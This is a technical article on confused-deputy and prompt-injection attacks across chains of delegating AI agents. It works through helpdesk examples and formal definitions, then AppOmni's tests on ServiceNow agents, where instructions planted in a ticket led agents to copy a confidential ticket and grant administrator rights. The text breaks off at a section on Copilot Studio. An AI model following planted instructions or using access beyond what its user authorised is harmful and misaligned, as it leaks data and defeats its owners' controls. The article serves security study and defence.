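# Transitive trust and confused-deputy attacks across chains of delegating AI agents

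## What a confused deputy is, and how authority passes between AI agents

A confused deputy is a program that is misled into using its legitimate permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Any program that acts for other people, such as a compiler or a payment service, can become one. Operators of shared computers encountered the problem in the 1970s. It matters again because of AI agents, programs in which a language model decides what to do next and calls other software to do it. Agents can pass work to one another, so the agent that finally acts may have permissions that the person who made the original request lacks. It may also be following text that neither that person nor the agent's owner wrote.

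The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (October 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had installed a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run) in a system directory called SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics to another file in SYSX about which language features people used. To allow this, Tymshare gave it a "home files license", which let a program write to any file in its own directory. That directory also held the billing records, in a file called BILL. A user who had learned the file's name gave it as the destination for his debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had the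 license, and the debugging output overwrote the bills.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but people have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to anything in SYSX, but the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote that code, and some users might be entitled to write there. It could refuse to write to BILL by name, but then somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever another sensitive file was added. The code for debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it, and became wrong when the company gave the compiler a licence for an unrelated purpose.

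On Hardy's account, the underlying problem was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, where authority means the actions that a person or program can cause. One source was the licence, and the other was the user, whose permissions passed to the compiler when he ran it. The compiler needed the licence to write the statistics and the user's permissions to write the debugging output. But a request to open a file contained only the file's name, and the operating system granted it if either source was sufficient. The programmers had no way to specify which authority they meant.

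Tymshare's engineers then added a system call that let a program "switch hats", choosing for each request whether to use its own licence or the user's permissions. A program using the user's permissions would fail to open BILL. But some applications soon needed more than two sets of permissions, and the fix did not obviously extend to permissions other than file access.

### Access lists and capabilities

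Hardy blamed the way the system recorded permissions. With an access control list, each resource carries a list of who may do what to it, and programs refer to the resource by name. With capabilities, a program holds unforgeable references, each of which identifies a resource and permits its use. The two look interchangeable because, in a table with a row for each user and a column for each file, the access lists are the columns and the capabilities are the rows.

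*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that this equivalence is a myth because the table leaves out how a request travels. Under access lists, a file's name and the permission to open it arrive separately, so one party's permission can open a file that another party named, as happened with BILL. Such systems depend on ambient authority, meaning permission that applies automatically because of who is running, without being named in the request. Under capabilities, the name and the permission are one object. Hardy's compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would pass in another for the debugging output file. A user without a capability for BILL could not have directed the output there.

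Miller and colleagues were careful not to overstate the benefit of this. They compared ambient authority to a ring of keys whose holder tries each one until the door opens. Separate, labelled keys let a program use the right one, but a badly written program can still try them all. They also noted that access-list systems in practice give permissions to broad accounts, while capability systems can give them to each running instance of a program. An AI agent that serves a whole company from one account is like an access-list system in this respect, because the account's permissions are the same whoever is asking and whatever the task.

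### Agents, tools and credentials

A tool is a function outside the language model that an AI agent can call, such as a database query, an e-mail service, or a command that changes a file. The model produces a structured request, a host program executes it, and the result comes back as more text for the model to read. An orchestrator is an agent that breaks a task into parts and hands them out to other agents, called sub-agents. A delegation chain runs from the person who made the first request (the originating user) through one or more agents to the tool that finally acts.

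The number of tools at the end of these chains has grown quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 89 sources, cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common interface through which agents reach tools. A rising share of them take actions.

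Language models have a weakness that Hardy's compiler did not. A model receives its owner's instructions, the user's request and any documents it has fetched as one body of text, with no reliable boundary between instructions to follow and content to read. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by putting instructions in text that the model will process, and the model follows them. The instructions can be in a document, web page or message that the agent retrieves, so the attacker doesn't need to contact the agent directly.

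What an agent can do depends on its tools and the credentials those tools run under, and a limit on either one can hold even when the other is broad. Google's *Safety and Security for AI Agents*, part of the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, gives an example of each. A database account with read-only rights blocks writing "no matter what the model decides". A developer can also build a query tool that accepts only read queries on two named tables, and fix that rule in settings the model cannot alter, even if the tool's account could do more. An inventory that lists an agent's tools without their credentials therefore gives a poor idea of its authority.

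An agent's credentials usually come from one of three places. The first is the agent's own service account. Google considers this adequate where all users have the same level of access, but warns that otherwise it is not enough protection on its own. The external system also records every action as the agent's, so developers have to log separately which user was behind it. Some platforms offer such accounts so that agents can do things their users can't. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* (2025), documentation for a widely sold workplace platform, describes an "AI user", a dedicated identity with fixed roles, which lets a task succeed even when a person with lower privileges starts it.

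An agent's authority can also come from the person who built it, whom Microsoft calls the maker in its documentation for Copilot Studio, a product for building agents. A maker can connect a tool with their own credentials, and everyone who later uses the agent then acts through the maker's account. Microsoft warns that a user might retrieve information or perform actions that only the maker's account permits. Copilot Studio allows makers to share their credentials this way by default. Administrators can forbid it, but agents that run on a schedule or in the background then fail because no user is present to sign in.

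In the remaining arrangement, the agent uses the credentials of whoever invoked it. This is ServiceNow's default, and Microsoft gives the example of a support agent that reads the tickets its user is allowed to see. The user gains no access he did not already have. But the agent is still likely to get more permission than the task requires because, as Google points out, common delegation methods offer a fixed set of permissions that are often too broad. Surapani and colleagues add that a permission such as "read files" does not specify which files the task concerns or who may receive the contents.

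One agent can combine these arrangements by running different tools under different identities. *Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026) observes that an agent may hold its own service credentials, tokens from its users and permissions tied to single tools at the same time. Such an agent is in the compiler's position, but with more sources of authority. A document number or customer identifier that the caller can influence takes the place of the file name BILL.

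### Ana, Ben and two tickets

A small helpdesk illustrates how authority passes between agents. Ana, an administrator, may read and update all tickets. Ben may create tickets and read his own. A triage agent answers questions from staff and reads tickets with the permissions of whoever is talking to it. A records agent takes requests from the triage agent and can read and update any ticket. Ticket 1 is confidential, and ticket 2 belongs to Ben.

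In the weak-requester case, the party asking has less authority than the agent that carries out the request. Ben asks the triage agent for the contents of ticket 1. The triage agent cannot open it with Ben's permissions, so it passes the request to the records agent, which runs under its own service account. The ticket system checks that account, finds that it may read everything, and returns ticket 1, which the agents pass back to Ben. No step checks whether Ben may read ticket 1. Hardy's story has the same gap, with a file name in place of the ticket number.

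In the planted-instruction case, the requester is fully authorised, but the agent follows text written by someone who is not. Ana asks for a summary of ticket 2, where Ben has written a request to copy ticket 1 into ticket 2. The triage agent treats Ben's request as part of its job and passes it to the records agent, which reads ticket 1 and writes its contents into ticket 2. Ben then reads them by opening his own ticket, ticket 2, as he is entitled to do. He has caused a change to a ticket that he had no permission to update, without sending any agent a request.

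The two cases respond differently to the choice of credentials. The table assumes that the model follows Ben's planted text.

| Credentials the records agent uses | Ben asks for ticket 1 | Ana asks for a summary of ticket 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own service account | Ben receives ticket 1 | Ticket 1 is copied into ticket 2 |
| Its builder's, where the builder is an administrator | Ben receives ticket 1 | Ticket 1 is copied into ticket 2 |
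| The originating user's | The ticket system refuses | Ticket 1 is copied into ticket 2 |

The standard advice for the first case is to run every agent with the originating user's credentials. This works there but does not prevent the second case, because Ana is allowed to read ticket 1 and update ticket 2, so every check passes. Hardy briefly mentioned an older, related problem: a user who runs a program gives it his authority, which Trojan horses exploit. Ana had no way to lend the agents only part of her authority, such as the right to read ticket 2 and nothing else.

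Capabilities leave the same gap unless they are handed out sparingly. Surapani and colleagues write that the confused deputy cannot arise under a strict capability discipline, because planted text has no channel for using unrelated authority. That is true of Ben's direct request, but it is true of Ana's only if her agents never received a capability for ticket 1. If she had passed an agent references to every ticket in the system, it could still copy one ticket into another. Miller and colleagues make a narrower claim that is easier to defend, which is that capabilities prevent the common kind of confusion, in which a malicious party names a resource that he may not touch. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that enforces the discipline along the whole chain.

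### Transitive trust

Both attacks succeeded because the records agent trusted the triage agent. Here, one agent trusts another when it acts on the other's requests without further checking where they came from. Trust becomes transitive when A trusts B, B trusts C, and A ends up acting for C although nobody decided that it should. At the helpdesk, one person decided that the records agent should serve the triage agent, and another decided that the triage agent should answer any member of staff and read any ticket it receives. Each decision is defensible by itself, but together they let Ben direct an agent that can rewrite every ticket in the system, either by asking the triage agent or by leaving text for it to read.

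ServiceNow's documentation describes a rule that allows this. When a person starts an agent, the platform checks that agent's access list against the person. It checks each later component's list against the identity that the previous component ran under. If Ben starts a workflow that runs as an AI user with administrator roles, the platform checks the next agent's list against the AI user, the check passes, and Ben's own roles no longer count in any later decision. An agent left on the default setting, which is to run as "the invoking user", then inherits the AI user's identity, because the invoking user can be a parent agent as well as a person. One elevated identity in the middle of a chain can therefore raise the privileges of everything after it. ServiceNow also offers a mode in which a human must approve a tool's action first.

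Delegation can lose information about the user and the task as well as permissions. Surapani and colleagues describe how an orchestrator summarises the user's task, gives a sub-agent a partial description, and leaves the sub-agent to call a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. In their example, a user authorises an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text asking for a side effect, such as a payment. The orchestrator hands the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that its own task was read-only, and the sub-agent executes it with a valid credential. The payment service can authenticate its caller but cannot tell that the instruction came from an e-mail.

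## Formal definitions and what they predict

Ben's request for ticket 1 and the text he left in ticket 2 both led the records agent to do something he had no permission to do. Recent definitions differ on whether both count as confused-deputy attacks. This matters because a team that builds its checks from one definition will leave open the attacks that definition omits.

### Three definitions

Gallo gives a causal definition in terms of principals and privileges. A principal is a person, organisation, agent or service whose permissions someone can state and check. A privilege pairs an operation with a resource, such as reading ticket 1. A deputy is confused when the user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege because of that request. Ben's request for ticket 1 meets all four conditions if a request relayed by the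 triage agent counts as his.

The planted instruction does not meet these conditions. If Ana is the user, the first condition fails, because she may read ticket 1 and update ticket 2. If Ben is the user, he lacks the right to update ticket 2, but he sent no request. He wrote a ticket that an agent working for Ana read.

Gallo also has a stricter definition. A user who starts a task selects some of her privileges, and this selection, C₀, limits everything that follows. A deputy is confused if a request leads it to do something outside C₀, even something the user could have done herself. If Ana selected only the right to read ticket 2, copying ticket 1 into it counts as a confused-deputy attack, but if she selected all her privileges, it does not.

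*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines a confused-deputy attack using a graph of permissions, in which an edge from one party to another means that the first may access or influence the second. The attack occurs when an agent acting for a logged-in user accesses a resource to which the agent has an edge but the user does not. The paper's example is an employee with no access to the personnel database who asks an agent for everyone's salary. Ben's request for ticket 1 has the same form. Ana's request for a summary does not, because she has an edge to ticket 1.

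Siu and colleagues define planted instructions separately, as indirect prompt injection, which occurs when an agent follows an instruction from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's objective. The second condition excludes outside instructions that the user wants followed, such as "bake at 350°F" in a recipe the user asked the agent to follow. Ben's text clearly does not serve Ana's objective, but its source may not count as unauthenticated. Siu and colleagues have in mind web pages, external files and logged-out users, whereas Ben is a colleague who may be logged in. If the ticket counts as a message from him, it falls outside their definition of injection.

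Siu and colleagues' general test for a secure action would still reject the copying, because it requires every action to serve the user's objective. The test also has a clause about sources, which accepts an instruction if its source is authenticated or if the action serves the objective. Any action that meets the first requirement therefore meets this clause too, so the clause is redundant. As a result, the test permits one of their own examples of a violation, in which a recipe page tells a shopping agent which of the user's payment cards to use, because paying for the ingredients serves the user's objective. The example seems a better guide than the test, because a stranger's text should not determine which card the agent uses.

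*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines privilege escalation as any agent action outside the minimal set needed to fulfil the user's request. Actions include tool calls and messages to other agents, along with their contents. To summarise ticket 2, the triage agent only needs to read ticket 2. Its message to the records agent is outside the minimal set, so the definition covers the planted instruction before anything has happened to ticket 1.

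The definition handles Ben's own request less well, because he asked for ticket 1 and reading it is exactly what his request requires. Ji and colleagues include malicious users among their threats, so they presumably intend to cover him. But their definition doesn't specify what a user may do, so it covers Ben only if whoever draws up the minimal set leaves out actions he has no right to cause. The definition does cover a weak requester that is itself an agent. If a search agent asks a lock agent to open the front door while a user is searching the web, opening the door is outside the minimal set.

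The definition from Siu and colleagues covers Ben's request but not the planted instruction, and the one from Ji and colleagues covers only the planted instruction. Gallo's definition covers Ben's request, and it covers the planted instruction only if Ana lent her authority for the task alone.

### Why a check must take the requester into account

Gallo proves that checking only the records agent's permissions cannot prevent the attack. Suppose that Ana and Ben each ask for ticket 1 through the same two agents. Each time, the records agent uses the same account to read the same ticket. Gallo describes each event by its operation, its resource and its lineage, which is the chain of steps that caused it. The two events differ only in lineage, so a rule that ignores lineage gives the same answer both times and either refuses Ana or serves Ben.

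A rule can distinguish the two events only if it uses something that differs between their lineages, such as the user's identity or a task number. That information can travel inside a credential or alongside it, as long as the check uses it.

Gallo derives from this that a system cannot simultaneously ignore lineage, let agents hold permissions of their own as well as those passed to them, and be safe from confused deputies. Gallo argues that systems should take lineage into account. Removing agents' own permissions would be impractical. Hardy's compiler, for example, needed its own licence to write the statistics.

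The proof is short because it follows mostly from the definitions. It shows that some record of the requester is necessary, but not that any particular record is sufficient. Attaching the user's name to each request, for example, would distinguish Ana from Ben but would not address the text in ticket 2.

### The intersection rule

Attenuation is the rule that each hand-off may keep or narrow authority and never widen it. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, builds a method of authorising actions on it. Instead of asking what the last agent in a chain may do, the system keeps a record of the whole chain. For each party it lists the permissions held at the moment of delegation and when they expire. If K₀ is the originating user's set of permissions and Kₙ is the last agent's, the effective authority is

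K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

after removing expired permissions. In words, an action may proceed only if everyone in the chain holds the permission for it. If every hand-off has already respected attenuation, the intersection is simply the last set, because each set lies inside the one before. The rule therefore makes a difference when an agent brings broader permissions of its own, as the records agent does.

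The helpdesk requires only four permissions: to read and to update each of tickets 1 and 2. Ana and the records agent have all four. Ben has only one, to read ticket 2. The triage agent can read whatever its current user can read, but has no permission to update anything. When it works for Ana, it can read both tickets.

Ben and the records agent share only the permission to read ticket 2, so the system refuses his request for ticket 1. Ana and the records agent share all four permissions. Ben's planted text needs two of these, to read ticket 1 and to update ticket 2, so the copying goes ahead. If the system also counts the triage agent's permissions, all three share only the two reading permissions, and the update fails. But it also fails when Ana herself asks the triage agent to have ticket 2 closed.

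| Whose permissions count | Ben asks for ticket 1 | Planted text asks for ticket 1 to be copied into ticket 2 | Ana asks for ticket 2 to be closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records agent only | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| User and records agent | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| User, triage agent and records agent | Refused | Refused at the update | Refused |

If the triage agent could read and update ticket 2 but had no access to ticket 1, Ana could close ticket 2 and the copying would fail. But if Ben's instruction were only to mark ticket 2 urgent, no choice of permissions could allow Ana's instruction and refuse Ben's, because both would require the same permission through the same chain.

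Ana could also lend fewer permissions. If K₀ contained only the right to read ticket 2, the copying would fail whatever the agents' own permissions were, as it would under Gallo's stricter definition. But something would have to turn her request into a list of permissions. Surapani and colleagues point out that a request such as "triage these tickets" expresses a goal that software cannot check actions against. A language model could do this, but it might make the list too broad, especially if it has already read Ben's text.

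### What strict narrowing costs

Under attenuation, a permission that one agent drops is lost for the rest of the chain. Gallo states this as a property of the model. An orchestrator must therefore hold every permission that any agent beneath it needs. If it directs one agent that reads tickets, another that changes payroll records and a third that sends e-mail, it must hold the permissions for all three tasks. Orchestrators often read incoming documents as well, so a planted instruction may reach the agent with the most authority to misuse.

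The alternative is to give each sub-agent a separate grant that traces back to the user without passing through the orchestrator. Surapani and colleagues describe two ways this could be done. In owner-mediated delegation, a person, or a policy set on that person's behalf, approves a specific action when it comes up. In server-mediated delegation, the server that controls the resource checks both the user and the agent. At the helpdesk, Ana could directly approve the records agent's update to ticket 2. This would start a second chain from her to the records agent, and the triage agent's lack of permission would not matter in it. Tallam's rules seem to require a new chain because they provide no way to add a permission to an existing chain.

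Separate grants take up the user's time and attention. Surapani and colleagues warn that frequent approval requests tire people out and encourage broad "remember my approval" settings, which bring back the standing permissions that the approvals were supposed to replace. They suggest matching the safeguards to the risk. An agent could carry narrow credentials for low-risk reading, servers could check medium-risk operations, and people could approve payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

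Gallo's third option is to count what a user may cause as well as what she may do directly. A customer who may cause a payment does not need access to the bank's systems, and a payment service that moves the money acts within the customer's authority. Similarly, the triage agent could hold the right to cause updates through the records agent without having an account that can write to tickets. Someone who stole the triage agent's credentials then could not use them to change a ticket directly, and the records agent could apply its own checks. But the triage agent could still cause the same updates as before, and planted text that misled it could still make it request them.

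This option also requires a translation between vocabularies. Ana may have the right to "resolve" a ticket, while the ticket system recognises only reading, updating and notifying. Gallo assumes the translation is sound and treats a loose one as a mistake in the policy, so the guarantee depends on the translation being sound.

### Who delegated, and where the text came from

The intersection rule leaves out the source of an instruction, which is the only difference between Ana closing ticket 2 and Ben's text marking it urgent. Surapani and colleagues propose keeping two separate graphs. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom. The other records where each piece of text or data came from (its provenance) and where it can go. Whenever an agent calls a tool, the system checks both graphs to determine what authority is available and whether the text behind the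 call is allowed to use it.

For Ben's request, the delegation graph runs from Ben through the two agents to ticket 1. Ben is not allowed to read that ticket, which is reason enough to refuse. The provenance graph gives no reason to refuse, because the instruction came from the agent's own user, who is a legitimate source of instructions.

With the planted text, the delegation graph still runs from Ana through the same agents, and every link is valid. The provenance graph has one path from Ben through ticket 2 to the triage agent's message, and another from ticket 1 into ticket 2, where Ben can read the contents. A system with only the delegation graph would therefore carry out the planted instruction, and one that used provenance only to look for outside instructions would let Ben read ticket 1. Ana's own request to close ticket 2 passes both checks. Ticket 2 belongs in both graphs because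 agents both act on it and read text from it.

The provenance graph is much harder to build. Software can log delegation events, such as one agent calling another. A log can also show that the triage agent read ticket 2 before it contacted the records agent, but not that the ticket caused the message. Siu and colleagues represent the missing information as an oracle, an idealised function that identifies which inputs a model treated as instructions when it chose an action. They accept that real systems have to infer this from a neural network's behaviour, and that a perfect implementation may not exist.

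A cautious system could instead assume that anything an agent has read may have influenced what it does next. It would then treat every action after the triage agent opened ticket 2 as possibly Ben's, including the ones Ana wanted. SEAgent, the defence Ji and colleagues propose, takes a similar approach. It uses a graph of messages and tool results, with rules about which paths through the graph are acceptable.

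### Agents that launch other agents

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report prepared for the Australian government, describes a variant of the confused-deputy attack. An agent that lacks a permission configures and launches a new agent to take the forbidden action, rather than finding an existing agent that has the permission. This can happen only on platforms that let agents create other agents.

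Suppose the triage agent cannot update tickets but can create helpers and assign them roles from a list that includes "ticket editor". It can then create an editor to update tickets for it. Making the deputy (the editor) more suspicious of requests would not help much, because the triage agent writes the editor's instructions. The weakness is the permission to launch agents. If that permission covers every role on the list, it effectively gives the triage agent the access of the most powerful role.

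If Ana is the user, the relation from Siu and colleagues does not cover this variant, because she is allowed to update tickets herself, even though the triage agent has bypassed a limit set by its owner. The minimal-set definition does cover it if she wanted only a summary. Under attenuation, the triage agent would gain no permissions by launching an editor, because the editor could have only permissions that the triage agent already had.

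That protection depends on the platform treating the new agent as the next link in the existing chain. If the editor starts its own chain under a service account, the platform has no earlier permissions to intersect with. Gallo acknowledges this gap. The model limits authority within a chain but does not determine when an agent may start a new one on its own authority. Agents sometimes have good reason to do so, as when Hardy's compiler wrote its statistics, but a misled agent might pass off as its own an action that someone else requested.

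Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing permissions at every delegation and checking authorisation at each privileged action, rather than once at the beginning. Because sub-agents can keep running after the supervisor that launched them has stopped, they also recommend time limits and shutdown signals that reach every sub-agent. Tallam gives every permission an expiry time that a hand-off can shorten but not extend. This limits how long a stray agent can do damage, but Surapani and colleagues note that a credential may remain valid after its task has finished.

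### Permitted steps with an unintended total

The intersection rule applies to one action at a time, so a chain with permission to read ticket 1 and update ticket 2 may copy the contents of ticket 1 into ticket 2. This can go wrong even without an attacker. Suppose Ana asks her agents to answer every open ticket, using anything relevant from past cases. An agent decides that ticket 1 is relevant to Ben's problem and quotes it in a reply to him. Ana authorised every step but would not have wanted the result.

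Surapani and colleagues describe the general pattern as reading a sensitive file and then sending an e-mail, where neither action is forbidden by itself. A rule that allows each action but forbids the combination must take account of earlier actions. Tallam's architecture therefore keeps a record of the session, so an agent that has read confidential material can lose its usual right to send anything outside the organisation.

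Siu and colleagues assess the whole course of a task as well as each action in it. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to find a recipe and order the ingredients, and the agent adds a frying pan to the order because the recipe recommends a brand. Nobody instructed the agent to buy it, and they classify this as drift from the task. Their framework also allows information to move only between parties that the permission graph connects. This rule would stop the reply that quotes ticket 1, if the system could trace where the agent got the words.

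In principle, the minimal-set definition from Ji and colleagues also covers the reply. It treats a message's content as part of the action, so a reply that quotes ticket 1 is a different action from one that doesn't. But applying the definition would require somebody to know in advance which replies were acceptable, and Ana delegated the writing because she didn't want to work that out herself.

An agent's actions can combine into an unintended result even when no single step or movement of data is forbidden. Surapani and colleagues describe an assistant that combines a person's calendar, location, e-mail and contacts and infers a relationship that none of these sources contains. They compare this to an old problem with statistical databases, in which a series of harmless queries can reveal a protected record. Database designers responded by auditing queries and adding noise to the answers,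 but these methods do not carry over directly to agents that combine many sources in ordinary language. As directions for research, Surapani and colleagues suggest limiting the cumulative use of information and requiring human approval for sensitive conclusions.

### What definitions cannot show

Another of Gallo's theorems states that a confused deputy is impossible in any valid execution. This follows from the definition of validity, which excludes any step that uses a privilege from outside the original selection. An agent may still attempt such a step, so a checker has to refuse it. Gallo assumes that the checker is sound and that nobody can forge the evidence of lineage, and leaves the construction of that evidence to other work. The model also covers only a single line of steps. Gallo has not yet extended it to cases where an orchestrator splits a task among several agents and merges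 the results, as orchestrators routinely do.

Tallam argues for the architecture's guarantees without formally proving them. A prototype of the decision-making component applied attenuation correctly in every trial and took only a few microseconds per decision, but Tallam has not tested the full system on a benchmark with live agents. The trials also do not show whether people can write permission sets narrow enough to stop planted instructions and broad enough for ordinary work.

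The definitions also depend on facts that nobody can look up, such as which actions a request needs and which text a model was following. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the minimal set of actions is often unknown in advance. Two competent reviewers could disagree about whether an action belongs in that set, and the definition doesn't include a way to resolve this.

A definition also cannot show how often an attack would succeed. Gallo's fourth condition is that the deputy acts as a consequence of the request, and the helpdesk examples assume that it does. Whether a particular agent would pass on Ben's text, or obey another agent that passed it on, depends on the model and the software around it, and only an experiment can establish that.

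## Demonstrations inside single vendors' agent platforms

In November 2025 the security company AppOmni published a test in which a commercial product did what the helpdesk agents do in Ana's case. Aaron Costello, who led AppOmni's research on hosted business software, ran the test on ready-made agents that ServiceNow supplied in Now Assist, its set of AI features. One agent recruited another, which copied a confidential ticket into one that an unprivileged user could read.

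### How ServiceNow's agents find each other

Now Assist agents can pass work to each other even when nobody has put them in the same workflow, if three conditions hold. The platform met all three by default. First, the language model must support agent discovery, as both available models did. Second, the agents must belong to the same team, and the platform automatically groups agents published to the same chat assistant. Third, each agent must carry a "discoverable" flag, which publishing switches on. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer* describes this flag as making an agent responsive to what users say, so an administrator who read it would have little reason to suspect that the flag also lets agents recruit each other.

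Two background components manage the hand-off. The AiA ReAct Engine passes information between agents and delegates tasks to them. When the engine needs an agent for a task, the Orchestrator searches for the most suitable one among the discoverable agents on the team attached to that chat channel. ServiceNow gives the Orchestrator a wider role that includes enforcing governance rules, but the test broke no rule about who may use which agent.

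### The test, one hand-off at a time

Costello published two agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. The "Categorize ITSM incident" agent reads support tickets and summarises them. The "Record Management" agent can read, create and update tickets and similar records. He also created a low-privilege account that could create tickets but not read other people's.

From that account he opened a ticket, INC0000002, and wrote instructions in its description field. Any agent reading the ticket was to copy the description of another ticket, INC0000001, into it before doing its own job, and to look for other agents if it could not do this alone. The low-privilege account had no access to INC0000001. He did not have to name the record agent, because the platform would search for a capable one. The table shows what happened to the request next, with the tickets labeled 1 and 2.

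| Step | Whose permissions apply | Why nothing stops it |
|---|---|---|
| The low-privilege user creates ticket 2, with instructions in it | His own | He may create tickets |
| The administrator asks the categorising agent to deal with ticket 2 | The administrator's | She may use the agent and read the ticket |
| The ReAct Engine and the Orchestrator find the record agent and give it the copying | The administrator's | The agent is discoverable and on the same team, and she may use it |
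| The record agent writes ticket 1's description into ticket 2 | The administrator's | She may read and update both tickets |
| The low-privilege user opens ticket 2 | His own | It is his ticket |

AppOmni stresses that Now Assist agents run by default with the permissions of whoever started the interaction, so here they followed the planted instructions with an administrator's permissions.

When the categorising agent recruited the record agent, the credential stayed the same but the available tools changed. The administrator's permissions already covered an update to ticket 2, but the categorising agent had no tool for making one. A reviewer who compared only the accounts used at each step would find no escalation.

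ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout, and AppOmni does not explain why it failed to catch the text. One possible reason is that a request to read one ticket and update another looks much like ordinary helpdesk work.

AppOmni also reports two worse outcomes, in less detail. More complex instructions led an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role, and where outgoing e-mail was available, agents could send the contents of records outside the company. Gaining the administrator role would be more serious, because the attacker would no longer need an agent. This outcome is plausible because AppOmni found in a January 2026 report that the record agent's tool could create records in any table, including the one that assigns roles to users. AppOmni had initially described that agent as confined to task records.

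### "Intended" behaviour

ServiceNow's security staff told AppOmni that the behaviours were intended, and the company updated its documentation to explain them better. Costello took a similar view of the mechanism, but not of the risk. The Hacker News, a security news site, quotes him as saying that the attack "isn't a bug in the AI" but follows from certain default options.

The reply is accurate in that each component worked as designed. But it leaves customers to prevent the attack themselves, since there is no faulty code to patch. A customer who never reread the documentation would have kept the same settings.

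Discovery was on by default, but letting tools run autonomously may not have been. AppOmni says that such attacks work only when the agents' tools run autonomously, and it lists "tool setup options" among the settings that made its own attack possible. ServiceNow's *AiAgent*, a guide for developers who define agents in code, gives "copilot" rather than "autopilot" as the default mode for a tool. However, the guide's full example sets every tool to "autopilot", including one that saves records to a database, and developers often start from examples.

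### What the recommended settings remove

AppOmni's first recommendation is to run any tool that changes records or sends e-mail in supervised mode, so that a person must approve each action. In the test, the administrator would have seen a proposal to overwrite ticket 2 when she had asked only for help categorising it. The agents could still read ticket 1, though, and the protection depends on the administrator noticing that the proposal doesn't match her request.

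If an administrator sets the property `sn_aia.enable_usecase_tool_execution_mode_override` to true, any agent with at least one autonomous tool runs all its tools without supervision. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* lists the property as false by default, so the advice is to keep the default.

The second recommendation is to split agents into teams that each do one job. If the categorising agent and the record agent are on different teams, the Orchestrator cannot offer one to the other, and planted text can trigger misuse of only the tools on the team that reads it. This would have stopped the copying, because the categorising agent could not write, according to AppOmni. Separate teams would not help when one team needs both to read outside text and to update records.

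Customers can also turn discovery off. ServiceNow's reference lists a property for its Virtual Agent chatbot that, when set to "NEVER", makes the chatbot answer questions without using AI agents. This removes the attack path through that chatbot, but also the feature. Limits on volume are less relevant. The same reference describes a "kill switch" that by default only warns, and only when at least 25 records have each triggered agents five or more times in the monitored period, a threshold that copying one ticket would not approach.

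AppOmni also advises monitoring agents by comparing the task a user set with the tools the agents then used. This could detect the copying, although perhaps only after it had happened. AppOmni sells a product for such monitoring, AgentGuard, and promotes it throughout the report, but the advice on settings does not depend on buying it.

### ServiceNow's later changes

In December 2025 ServiceNow released role masking, which applies the intersection rule to roles, the bundles of permissions that administrators assign to users. According to ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents*, an agent running as the user who invoked it gets only the roles that the user has and that are also on an approved list. Workflows, agents and tools can each have such a list. ServiceNow checks the lists in that order, and each can only narrow what the previous one allowed. Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, writes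 that builders must now configure the feature for every agent.

Such narrowing would have limited the damage in AppOmni's test but would not have prevented the copying. If the administrator had approved only a helpdesk role for the record agent, and that role carried no right to assign roles, planted text could not have created a new administrator. But a role that lets an agent handle tickets normally covers both ticket 1 and ticket 2, so the copying would still have happened. A read-only list for the categorising agent might have blocked it, if that list also bound the agent it recruited. However, Chen describes narrowing from a workflow to its agents and their tools, and the two agents in the test shared no workflow.

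According to ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents*, updated in March 2026, agents inherit all of the user's roles unless a system property is set to true, and this inheritance may increase the risk of privilege escalation. Masking also does not apply to agents that run under a fixed "AI user" identity.

Those agents remain open to the weak-requester case. The *AiAgent* guide describes separate settings for who may invoke an agent and whose identity it runs under. Its sample code for a fixed-identity agent lets "any authenticated user" invoke it, which is harmless only if the fixed account can do little. On newly activated instances, ServiceNow denies access to an agent until someone writes an access list for it, so someone must at least decide who may invoke it.

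### A supervised tool and a false identity

AppOmni's January 2026 report describes a separate flaw, named BodySnatcher. ServiceNow had added connections that let outside AI agents communicate with its own. These connections used the same built-in secret on every customer's system. Anyone with the secret could claim to be any user by giving that user's e-mail address, and the platform did not require a second proof of identity. Without logging in, Costello posed as an administrator and had the record agent create a new user and make it an administrator.

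The record agent's tool was in supervised mode, so the agent stopped to ask for confirmation before each change. Costello could not see these requests because the agent's replies went to an address he did not control. He sent approvals after a short wait, and the platform accepted them as the administrator's.

This differs from both helpdesk cases. The attacker had no authority, but the first step of the chain recorded him as an administrator, and every later check relied on that record. The intersection rule would not have helped, because it would have started from the administrator's permissions. Human approval protects a chain only if the platform knows who is approving. AppOmni's main recommendation is therefore to require a second proof of identity when linking an outside account to a ServiceNow user.

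AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow did not call the behaviour intended, and within a week it had changed the credentials, removed the record agent and notified customers. The record agent, one of the two agents in the ticket test, no longer comes with the product, but customers can build their own equivalents. AppOmni also showed that this route could run any active agent, even one that nobody had published to a chat channel, so unused agents belong in any inventory of what an attacker could reach.

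### Copilot Studio's connected agents

Connected Agents, a feature Microsoft introduced in Copilot Studio in 2025, lets one agent use another's tools and knowledge, so a developer who has built an e-mail tool for one agent doesn't have to rebuild it for the next. Zenity Labs' *Connected Agents* shows how this can lead to the weak-requester case.

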